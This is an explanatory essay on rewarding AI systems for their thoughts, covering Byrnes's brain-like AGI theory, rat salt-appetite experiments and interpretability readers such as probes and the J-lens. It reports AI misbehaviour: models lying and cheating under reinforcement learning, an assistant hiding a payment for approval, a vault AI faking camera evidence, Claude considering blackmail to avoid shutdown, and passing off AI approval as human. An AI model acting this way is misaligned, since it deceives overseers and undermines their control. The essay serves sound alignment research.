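In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that language models and brain-like AGIs produce skilful output for different reasons. For a language model, he says, the reason is 99% that a human would have written something similar in the circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, it is 99% that the output is part of an explicit plan that the AI wants to carry out. A language model may be honest because it imitates people who are mostly honest. Any honesty in a brain-like AGI would have to come from its reward function and training environment.

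Developers also train newer models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a program can verify, which adds to the models' abilities. Byrnes notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He does not offer this as proof of his thesis, because developers can easily notice and train away lies as obvious as those of OpenAI's o3 model. The behaviour he predicts would look like honesty to the people checking for it, so the record of current models is weak evidence for either side.

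He expects the balance to shift as developers train models harder and on longer tasks, which would dilute what the models learned from human text and remove the protection that short tasks provide. He therefore says the argument would apply equally well to language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. In 2025 he judged that this was not yet true, and he has given no figure for how large reinforcement learning's share would have to be.

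## How the human brain may do it

Byrnes thinks thought-based rewards can work mainly because people seem to have them. Compassion stops him from pressing Omega's button even though nobody would find out. But if a brain rewards and punishes thoughts, some part of it has to turn thoughts into numbers without researchers to collect labelled examples and fit a probe. Byrnes has a theory of how the brain does this. Experiments on rats support some of it, but the parts about compassion are largely conjecture.

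### Thoughts, predictors and reward

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a world-model from experience and produces thoughts, which here include whatever a person is seeing, remembering, planning or imagining. The steering subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. It controls innate reactions such as salivating, and it computes reward. Byrnes's book-length preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division and calls it a remarkable synthesis of the research.

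The two systems do not share a set of representations. A genome can specify a circuit that makes salt rewarding when the body lacks it, but not that crisps are salty or which neurons will come to represent crisps in a particular person's cortex.

Small predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, connect the two. When someone eats a crisp, nerves from the tongue send a salt signal straight to the steering subsystem. The salt predictor receives a large number of signals from the cortex, and it learns to output the salt signal slightly before it arrives. If $h_t$ is the state of the cortex at time $t$, and $z$ is the signal from the tongue a short time $\delta$ later, learning reduces the squared error

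$$\bigl(g(h_t) - z_{t+\delta}\bigr)^2.$$

After enough meals, the predictor responds to whatever pattern in the cortex usually comes before a salty taste, even when the person is only planning to open a packet of crisps. So $g$ is a reader in the sense used for the accounting assistant, but its training labels come from the body.

The steering subsystem combines the outputs of many such predictors:

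$$R = f\bigl(z,\; g_1(h), \dots, g_n(h),\; u\bigr),$$

where $z$ now stands for everything the senses are reporting and $u$ is the state of the body, such as its level of salt. The genome fixes $f$, while each $g_i$ is learned.

One of the predictors forecasts how good things are about to be in general, which makes it the value function. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes guesses that in rodents it takes up about a fifth of the extended striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. Hundreds of others, which he calls visceral predictors, share a much smaller area, and each forecasts something specific, such as salt or nausea.

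Byrnes calls this arrangement "ersatz interpretability" because the steering subsystem gets only the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the current thought involves eating, or at least something that has accompanied eating in the past. Those answers would not distinguish, for example, an honest tax return from a fraudulent one. Real interpretability, in his sense, would let someone look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing and why.

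### One prediction for each drive

A brain has many drives, and a plan can be attractive because of any of them. An ordinary value function hides this because it returns a single number. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes proposed that programmers train a separate value prediction for each component of the reward and add the predictions up only when the agent compares plans:

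$$V = \sum_i w_i V_i.$$

Suppose the accounting assistant has three drives and is choosing between two summaries. With every weight $w_i$ set to 1, its predictions might look like this:

| Plan | Finishing the work | Owner's approval | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the second payment | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Report it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The table shows that the assistant leaves the payment out because of the owner's approval. If the programmers set the weight on approval to zero, the totals become 1 and 4, and the assistant reports the payment. They could also score each plan by its lowest entry, so that the assistant follows a plan only if its score on every drive is acceptable. Reporting the payment would then score 0, and leaving it out would score −1.

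The separate predictions remain useful when nobody understands the plan itself. An agent might like a concentration technique because it once helped with proving theorems, which helped with fixing code, and so on through ten more steps back to a drive. The table would still show which drive those steps lead back to.

The change also takes effect at once, which it wouldn't in an agent with a single value function. Byrnes imagines an alien that deletes a man's desire to be admired. With a single value function, the man would keep telling jokes until he had watched people laugh a few times and felt nothing. He would keep watching football for much longer, because he never noticed that he became a fan in order to fit in. With separate predictions, habit would still bring both activities to mind, since the proposal doesn't change the policy, but he would find them unappealing as soon as he considered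 them. Byrnes estimates that the extra predictions would increase computation by only a few percent.

Commenters pointed out that machine learning already had a similar technique, called successor features. One also objected that an agent with a world-model doesn't need such a technique, because it can foresee that admiration will no longer be rewarded and change its plans right away. The objection holds for an agent that works out the reward of each outcome it foresees, but not for one that judges plans by learned estimates, as Byrnes thinks people do. He has since come to believe that the brain does more or less what he proposed.

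Splitting the value function doesn't make any of the drives more accurate. If the owner approves of flattering summaries, the approval column will correctly be high for flattery, and the programmers will have to find out about the flattery some other way.

### A spider out of sight

The visceral predictors come before the reward in the calculation, and the value function comes after it. *Reward Function Design* uses a spider to explain why the order matters. A genome can build a circuit that detects a big spider in a person's field of view. It can't build one that detects a spider behind the sofa, because that spider is represented only as a belief within the person's learned world-model. Both spiders are dangerous, so a good reward function would penalize both.

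Suppose first that the brain has no spider predictor and that only the value function generalizes. Seeing the spider gives a reward of −10. The thought of a spider behind the sofa has a lot in common with the sight of one, so the value function gives it −6. But the actual reward for that thought is 0. If 30% of the error is corrected each time the person has the thought, the estimate goes to −4.2, then to about −2.9, and after ten times it is about −0.2, so the person has learned that a spider stops mattering once it is out of sight.

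Suppose the brain also has a predictor that has learned from visible spiders and returns 0.6 for the thought of a hidden one. The steering subsystem turns this into a reward of −6. The value function's estimate of −6 is then correct, so learning doesn't change it, and the person keeps avoiding the sofa. Byrnes calls the case without the predictor generalization downstream of the reward signal, and the case with it generalization upstream of the signal.

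The predictor has the same problem, because it learns too. Its label is 1 when a spider is visible and 0 otherwise, so each time the person thinks about the sofa and no spider appears, the predictor's output should fall, just as the value function's did. This may not matter much with spiders, since people who believe a spider is close often see it soon afterwards, which keeps the predictor trained. It may matter more with a friend on another continent, whom someone can think about every day for a year without seeing in person.

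### A detector of people

Byrnes's answer, in the case of people, is that the predictor doesn't learn all the time. He proposes that the steering subsystem contains a circuit for what he calls the social attention reflex, and that a short-term predictor upstream of it learns to recognize when a person is attending to somebody. The predictor updates only when other people are physically present, but its output reaches the steering subsystem at all times. In symbols, the update to its weights $w$ is

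$$\Delta w = \alpha\, p\,\bigl(z - g(h)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $z$ is 1 when the reflex occurs and 0 otherwise, and the gate $p$ is 1 in company and 0 when the person is alone. In company, attention turns towards other people and away again, so the predictor can get examples of both kinds. When the person is alone and thinks about the friend abroad, $g(h)$ is high and $p$ is 0, so the friend's absence has no effect on the weights.

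This works only if the gate turns learning off when a person is alone. Otherwise, thoughts of absent people would gradually stop registering. The circuit that sets $p$ also has to detect other people from simple cues that a genome could specify, perhaps faces and voices, because it can't rely on the predictor it is training.

Byrnes thinks that two kinds of reward depend on this detector. One of them, Sympathy Reward, is positive when a friend is happy and negative when she is suffering. It depends on what one believes about her as well as on what one sees, so someone who hears that a friend's operation went well gets the reward at that moment, even if the friend is a thousand miles away. Sympathy Reward comes from what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit, which can also make people enjoy an enemy's misfortune.

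Approval Reward responds to what other people think of oneself. Suppose an important person makes a confusing remark, and an hour later the listener realizes it was a compliment. The reward comes with the realization, when nothing outside the listener's head has changed. Imagined approval also triggers the reward, though more weakly than real approval. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, each time for a tiny reward.

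Approval Reward does not particularly push people towards kindness. If a man's friends like baggy jeans, he feels a little pride when he wears them and when he mocks a stranger in skinny ones. So an AI with a working copy of this drive would adopt the standards of whoever it admired, whatever those standards were.

### The salt experiment

The best evidence for a mechanism of this kind comes from research on how rats respond to salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall while a sound played. A tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by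 nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as before. More than 80% of the rats also responded to the salt lever alone with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. Some days later, once their bodies had recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction,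 again before the rats had retasted the solution.

The rats' response to the lever needed no practice, but the drugs had until the next day to work. Byrnes instead describes the rats as changing almost instantly upon injection.

In a second group of 21 rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The salt lever and the salt shortage together raised Fos levels by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and by more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The shortage without the lever had smaller effects in fewer places.

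An agent that stored only a value for each lever could not have behaved this way, because every memory of the salt lever was bad. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had also learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and that their brains worked out a new value for that taste from the current state of the body. This also explains why the sugar lever did not become more attractive, as it would have if the rats' appetite had increased in general.

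An earlier model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), expresses the reversal as a formula. Leaving out a term for later rewards, the lever's motivating value is

$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa,$$

where $r$ is the value learned in training and $\kappa$ represents the state of the body and brain. If $r$ is −2 and the body is as it was in training, then $\kappa = 1$ and the value stays at −2. If salt shortage raises $\kappa$ to 150, the value becomes about +3. The formula describes what happened but doesn't explain why $\kappa$ rose for one lever and not for the other. For that, some signal in the brain has to indicate salt in particular.

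In Byrnes's theory, the salt predictor gives the same output before and after the injection, because the lever still signals salt. The injection changes $u$, the state of the body, so the innate function $f$ now turns the same prediction into a positive reward.

Other laboratories had found similar effects before. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), Stouffer and White let rats drink salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days, then let them move between the compartments with nothing to drink in either. Salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats the water compartment, and when the researchers swapped which rats were deprived, the preferences reversed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the underlying idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned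 cue for food becomes more or less attractive depending on hunger, as the food itself does.

### Other explanations of the rats

*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post that Byrnes has since marked as deprecated, discusses an explanation that doesn't need thought-based reward. The rat's brain might contain a planner that can apply the true reward function to any situation it imagines. DeepMind's AlphaZero can do this in chess, where it can check whether any position it thinks of is a win. A rat with such a planner would imagine salt water in its mouth, compute how rewarding that would be in its present state, get a high value and go to the lever. Its reward function could be entirely outcome-based, because the planner would just be applying it to an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

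Byrnes has three objections to the idea that the brain plans by running its real reward calculation on hypothetical situations. The calculation involves hormones, several brain regions and thousands of pain receptors, so running it on hypothetical situations seems unrealistic. He can't see how the cortex would query it. He also finds this kind of planner hard to reconcile with good evidence that the brain uses learned predictions of reward to choose between thoughts.

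The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a rat that only needed to evaluate salt would not have to simulate its pain receptors. The rats' behaviour is better evidence against the planner. Pressing the lever had never produced salt, and the squirt came whether or not the rat went near the lever. A planner would have predicted that gnawing the lever had no effect, unless the rat was mistaken about how the apparatus worked. The behaviour makes more sense if the lever itself had become attractive.

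Still, the two explanations are similar, because in both a fixed calculation receives a representation of salt that isn't there. In Byrnes's theory the result is a real reward that trains the value function, while the planner uses the result to make a choice and then discards it. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether expecting salt is enough to teach a rat something new. The Fos measurements don't distinguish them, because they show that neurons were active but not what the activity meant.

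Byrnes also raises the possibility that an ordinary value function learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, and generalized from there. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and some of their food must have been slightly salty. He thinks this explanation is less likely, because of other experiments, but worth checking.

One of those other experiments seems at first to contradict the salt result. In work that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine reviewed in 2002, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water would relieve their thirst.

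Byrnes explains the difference by the number of steps between the cue and the reward. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed the sugar lever still had to walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. He proposes that visceral predictions fade over a few seconds or a few steps, while the value function extends much further ahead. As evidence, he cites a finding from the same line of research that rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but didn't open the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might account for this, though a more careful study in 1995 also found that direct experience mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

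On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he saw the stalls.

### Expected, remembered and imagined rewards

Much of the neuroscience of salt shows that reward depends on the state of the body, but not that it depends on thought. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when a rat tastes salt, the response of its dopamine neurons depends on whether its body needs salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a measure of how far its body is from balance. An outcome-based reward function could include these effects. The lever test is evidence that reward also depends on thought,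 because the rats had no salt in their mouths and their brains could only have been evaluating a prediction.

Neuroscientists describe that prediction in terms close to Byrnes's. Robinson and Berridge attribute the rats' new desire to a sensory memory of saltiness, which the brain gave a positive value for the first time. Dayan and Berridge add that the memory need not be vivid, and that the lever doesn't make the rat hallucinate salt. But in every trial the lever was in front of the rat and had just prompted the memory. The experiment didn't test whether a rat in an empty cage would be rewarded for remembering salt, as a person may be for remembering a compliment.

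Dopamine's role is also complicated. In the same study that found dopamine neurons responding to the body's need, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the rats' appetite for salt. A salt-deprived rat's appetite for salt therefore doesn't seem to depend on dopamine in that region.

It is well established that animals can put a new value on an expected taste without having experienced that taste in their current state. Byrnes hypothesizes that they do this with small supervised predictors that feed an innate circuit. He lists checking his neuroscience as an open research problem, and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet written a careful analysis of whether it is right.

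### From salt to other minds

Someone can accept this mechanism for salt and still doubt that it produces compassion. The salt predictor learns from a reliable label, since the tongue detects salt whenever it is present. The person-detector's label is less reliable because it comes from cues that suggest another person is nearby. But Sympathy Reward also needs a signal for what the other person is feeling, and no sense organ detects someone else's pain.

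The most obvious source is a predictor that has learned from one's own pain. The thought of a friend burning her hand shares concepts with the thought of burning one's own, so the predictor might respond to both. But each time the friend gets burned, one's own hand is fine, and that label trains the predictor to tell the two apart. This is the spider problem again, and being in the same room as the friend makes it worse, because one feels no pain there either. A brain could still use the brief response that occurs before the correction, or stop the predictor from learning at such moments. Either would require an additional mechanism, for which the salt experiment provides no evidence.

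The theory also has difficulty explaining compassion at a distance. Byrnes explains the thirsty rats by saying that visceral predictions fade within seconds or after a few steps, yet in the Omega case he feels compassion for aliens he could never meet. In January 2026 he added a note that he had oversimplified, and that some visceral predictions in humans seem to extend further than the watermelon story suggests. If so, we can learn little from rats about the part of the theory that matters most for compassion.

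People might instead come to care about each other by generalizing from their own pains and pleasures. Byrnes rejects this for the reason he gives about the spider, that a learning algorithm would soon learn that other people's pain doesn't lower its reward. His argument is strong against generalization that nothing reinforces, but weaker if parents and friends keep rewarding kindness and punishing cruelty. Motives learned that way might not survive an offer like Omega's, though.

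Another view is that the genome builds in far more than Byrnes allows. He imagines the psychologist Steven Pinker explaining the rats by an innate module for food and diet, though he admits he may be caricaturing Pinker. If people were likewise born with a module for understanding other people, an innate circuit could connect directly to it, without a learned predictor. Byrnes can't see how such a module would connect to everything a person learns later. A neural network has no such innate module, so a designer who wanted to copy human compassion would have to use Byrnes's version, with its learned predictor.

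Byrnes says that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from reward and practically none on what the reward function is. When a commenter asked how anyone could work out what produces human social instincts, he replied that he didn't know, but that a detailed map of the cells and connections in some part of the hypothalamus, for example, might give a helpful hint. He has since worked on the question and thinks he has made progress.

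## Finding the right concept inside a learned model

Programmers who want to reward thoughts have to write the reward code before training, but the code must refer to concepts that the agent acquires only during training. Nothing in the trained network is labeled "owner" or "conceal", and a second assistant trained from a different random start would encode the same concepts in different patterns of activation. The genome has the same problem, because the tongue's signals identify salt for the brain but people have no innate detector for concealment.

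Unlike the genome, developers can pause training, study their particular network, build a reader for it, and resume training with the reader in the reward function. They still have to locate the concept among thousands of activations and check that it is the one they meant.

### Ways to build a reader

A linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples and flags a concept when its score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, is positive. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built probes for concepts that a prompt implies but never names. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that used different clues to point to China and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts in the study. If every prompt had asked for a capital city, the probe would have partly detected questions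 about capitals.

Good examples of concealment are harder to collect. Real cases may be rare, and the successful ones are mislabeled because nobody noticed them. Developers can stage some by instructing the model to deceive, but then the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the concealment. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that probes are correlational. A probe can recover information that the network encodes but never uses.

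A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where nearly all the coefficients $f_i$ are zero at any moment. Each direction is called a feature. The labelling comes afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. Training the dictionary is expensive, and a name that suits the strongest examples may not suit the weaker ones. The dictionary may also have no entry for the concept that the developers want, or may spread it over a dozen entries.

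Other researchers search for a pattern with the right logical structure. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2022. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and looked for a probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ behave like the probabilities of a statement and its denial. It minimizes

$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

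The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Neither term requires anyone to know the right answers. But other things besides truth also reverse between "yes" and "no". If the question is whether the supplier got paid twice, "the owner believes it" fits the formula as well as "it happened". Farquhar, Varma and others showed in 2023 that this happens in practice. When their prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the search often found a probe that tracked her opinion instead of the correct answer.

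Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a different source of labels, the model's own vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures which words an activation would tend to make the model say. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the network's final layer at that position and at later ones. The researchers calculated the size of this effect in a thousand samples of ordinary text and averaged it:

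$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses to produce its next word, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves the general tendency to say a word, now or later. The score for any one word is again a linear probe, but its weights don't have to be fitted to examples of the concept.

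For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the pattern changed the answer to match in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps show that the pattern contributes to the answer, which correlational probes can't show. Most of the results come from Anthropic's own models, but the code is public, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

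The J-lens works only for concepts whose name is a single token. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive, the word "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black". The researchers partly fixed this with a template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and recorded the average activation just before the word would appear. This lens found "blackmail", but developers must choose its vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

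The most expressive readers describe activations in words. Some feed an activation back into the model with a request to describe it. Others train a separate model, either to answer questions about activations or to write descriptions from which another model can reconstruct them. Gurnee and colleagues built the oracle lens, which is related to the reconstruction method and describes an activation in a list of short phrases. In the blackmail test, its phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". Phrases like these reveal relations that a list of single words leaves out. However, they accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations on average, and the method requires training two extra models. Any system that writes fluent descriptions can also make things up, so a reward based on such a description would depend on the describing model's guesses as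 well as on the agent's thoughts.

### Two readers that fit the same labels

Suppose developers want an AI to have something like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, so they need a reader for the belief that a friend is suffering. In a very simplified network, the activation $h_1$ is 1 when the network represents her as suffering, and $h_2$ is 2 when she looks as if she is suffering. Otherwise both are 0. In every training example, the friend either suffers and looks it, or does neither. Three readers then fit the labels perfectly, each giving 0.5 when she suffers and −0.5 when she doesn't:

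| Later situation | A: $h_1 - 0.5$ | B: $0.5h_2 - 0.5$ | C: $0.2h_1 + 0.4h_2 - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hides her pain | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| She acts out pain in a play | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The developers want reader A, but standard training methods favour small weights, and C has the smallest weights of all the readers that fit. C responds mainly to appearances because this network happens to represent appearances more strongly. Collecting a million more examples of the same kind wouldn't change the result.

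A single new example would resolve the ambiguity. If the developers add an example of the friend acting in a play and label it −0.5, the weight on $h_2$ has to be zero, and only reader A fits the labels. So labels can settle the meaning whenever developers know about an ambiguity and can produce a case that resolves it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined how far this remedy can go in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they put a fake diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fake. The developers therefore attach a reporter, which uses the predictor's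 internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is a reader in this report's sense. Because the AI chooses actions partly by the reporter's answers, a bad reporter would encourage tampering.

People can supply correct labels only for cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit all of those labels. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They disagree once the AI finds a trick that no person would notice, which is when the developers need the reporter most. If the labelers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator because it copies the mistake.

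Christiano and colleagues test remedies by imagining a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for any possible world in which it fails. The builder first proposes having a person operate the vault and try to fool the other people watching. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check. The operator's labels would then be correct where an observer's would be wrong. The breaker then imagines a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses but still reasons only with human concepts, so it would miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

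Next, the builder gives people AI assistants that help them learn new science. The breaker answers that gradient descent might reach the same knowledge with far less computation than any way of explaining it to people, so human understanding would fall behind. Finally, the builder searches directly for the changes to a person's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker points out that the best picture for predicting video might have nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", so a person who adopted it couldn't answer the original question.

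Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can conceive of any case where it fails, however unlikely. By this standard, they conclude that better data alone can't guarantee an honest reporter and that training would also need some built-in preference for direct translation. The methods they considered for creating that preference failed too. Still, they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already represents what is going on and translating this may be the most natural way to answer.

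The result is in one way too optimistic for thought-based rewards, because Christiano and colleagues consider only plain facts about the outside world, such as the location of a diamond, and set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do. A reward for honest intentions depends on the answers to those questions. The developers of the accounting assistant can check a ledger to see whether the supplier got paid twice, but they have no comparable record of why the assistant left the payment out.

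### Concepts with no counterpart

Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that what people care about is a function of variables in their own models of the world. The owner of the firm cares whether the supplier was treated fairly, and "fair treatment" is a concept in the owner's model of business, not a sensor reading or a list of the positions of atoms. To make an AI care about fair treatment, a programmer needs a pointer from the owner's concept to something that matches it in the AI's world-model, and there may be no match. Byrnes adds that some human variables, such as ghosts, don't correspond to anything in the world either.

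Even a good pointer can stop working when the AI's understanding improves. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His agent has a goal defined over the states of one model of the world and then replaces that model with a better one. Suppose the accounting assistant at first represents a payment as a single event, then learns that a bank authorizes, clears and settles each payment, and that some authorizations never settle. If the bank authorizes an invoice twice and settles it once, there is no principled way to tell from a reader for the old concept whether the firm has paid twice. De Blanc proposed finding a mapping between the two models' states that makes the effects of the agent's actions as similar as possible, then using that mapping to transfer the goal. He worked through this on very small models, where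 a computer can compare every state.

Wentworth's own hopeful answer is that many concepts are natural abstractions. On this view, any capable learner in our world would arrive at something like "tree" or "payment", because those concepts summarize information useful for predicting other things. Christiano and colleagues make a similar suggestion. If people studying an alien model from the inside found the true correspondence between it and everyday objects, that correspondence might be obviously right, even if science would have taken thousands of years to produce the model.

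Evidence from language models supports this view for ordinary concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the J-lens readout, and replacing its pattern with the pattern for "long" changed the Chinese answer to "long". Models that learn from human text seem to acquire many human concepts. But the J-lens can only output words, so it would find concepts that resemble words whatever else the network contained. The part of an activation that it captures never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, though that part has a disproportionate effect on answers. When the researchers split a probe for an unspoken concept into the portion that the J-lens captures and the rest, swapping the captured portion redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. These results don't show what concepts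 an AI would form if it learned mainly from its own experience, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI.

Developers may not need a perfect correspondence. Christiano and colleagues count only clear errors as failures, such as answering that the diamond is in the room when it is gone. A reader for concealment could likewise be useful without resolving every question about half-settled payments. However, the agent has a reason to look for plans that fall in these borderline cases if they bring more reward.

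### Having a concept in mind

Suppose a reader has found exactly the right concept, one that responds whenever the accounting assistant represents hiding a payment from the owner. The assistant deserves a penalty if it is planning to hide a payment. But the concept also responds when the assistant suspects that the supplier has hidden one, rejects the idea as dishonest, or writes a story about an embezzler, and none of these deserves a penalty.

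The J-lens doesn't reliably separate these. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy out an unrelated sentence while a prompt told them to think about something, such as citrus fruit, and the word "orange" appeared in the readout. But for concepts like this one, mentioning the target in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, had almost as strong an effect. The target appeared about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it. Describing the target as irrelevant to the task suppressed it more, but didn't remove it completely. If the assistant's instructions include the sentence "never conceal a payment", a reader of this type may therefore respond to concealment continually.

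In two of their case studies, the readout included "fake" and "fraud", but for opposite reasons. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, recognized that they were fake, and ignored them. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 had a second AI approve an action and then passed the approval off as a human's. A penalty on those words would punish the model for recognizing a deception as well as for committing one.

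The blackmail test shows that a model can consider an action without intending it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. By the end of the emails, before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "threatening". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the test. A reader that treated those words as evidence of a plan would have raised false alarms. However, at least some of the model's restraint came from recognizing that it was being tested. The readout also included "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

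When Sonnet 4.5 plays a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often rank high at the start of its reply, but they don't when it speaks as Claude. Developers could therefore let the reader ignore any dark thought accompanied by "fictional". This would excuse the Christmas story, but it would also excuse a harmful plan that a model made in a real situation it had mistaken for a test.

Some evidence about wanting comes from an experiment in which the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of a reply for it, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the readout, much more than when the reply started with the preferred option, a factual error or a choice that was wrong for somebody else. In 88% of cases the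 model still went on to argue for the rejected option. A reader might use this signal to detect a conflict between what a model argues and what it prefers, but the signal doesn't identify what the model would rather have.

Interventions can give stronger evidence than readouts about whether a concept is part of a plan. In one experiment, a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the readout already contained "fight", which the model later used as the rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light" and also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been choosing words to reach a planned ending. Each intervention needs an alternative thought to swap in and an extra run of the model. This would add a lot of computation to every training step, so interventions are better suited to checking a reader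 than to replacing one.

A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. While a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer to the first task, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Conversely, models broke lines of text at the right width with no number in the readout, although numbers appeared when someone asked how long the line was. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might likewise become so well practised that it no longer passes through the representations the J-lens captures.

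In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests scoring plans by how well they match the concept "the humans will remain in control". A further problem with this is that a plan to keep humans in control and a plan to make humans think they are in control involve nearly the same concepts, arranged differently. The J-lens returns an unordered collection of words, so it doesn't show how they fit together. A reader for an emotion may not show whose emotion it is either. Earlier work cited by Gurnee and colleagues found that models use the same directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the AI itself.

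Current readers that produce phrases come closest to separating such cases, since a phrase can describe who is hiding what from whom. But in most positions the oracle lens's phrases simply continued the surrounding text, so in a story about fraud they would describe fraud. A linear probe can learn a particular distinction if developers give it contrasting examples, such as someone concealing a payment and someone investigating the concealment, but it may still fail on distinctions that nobody thought to include.

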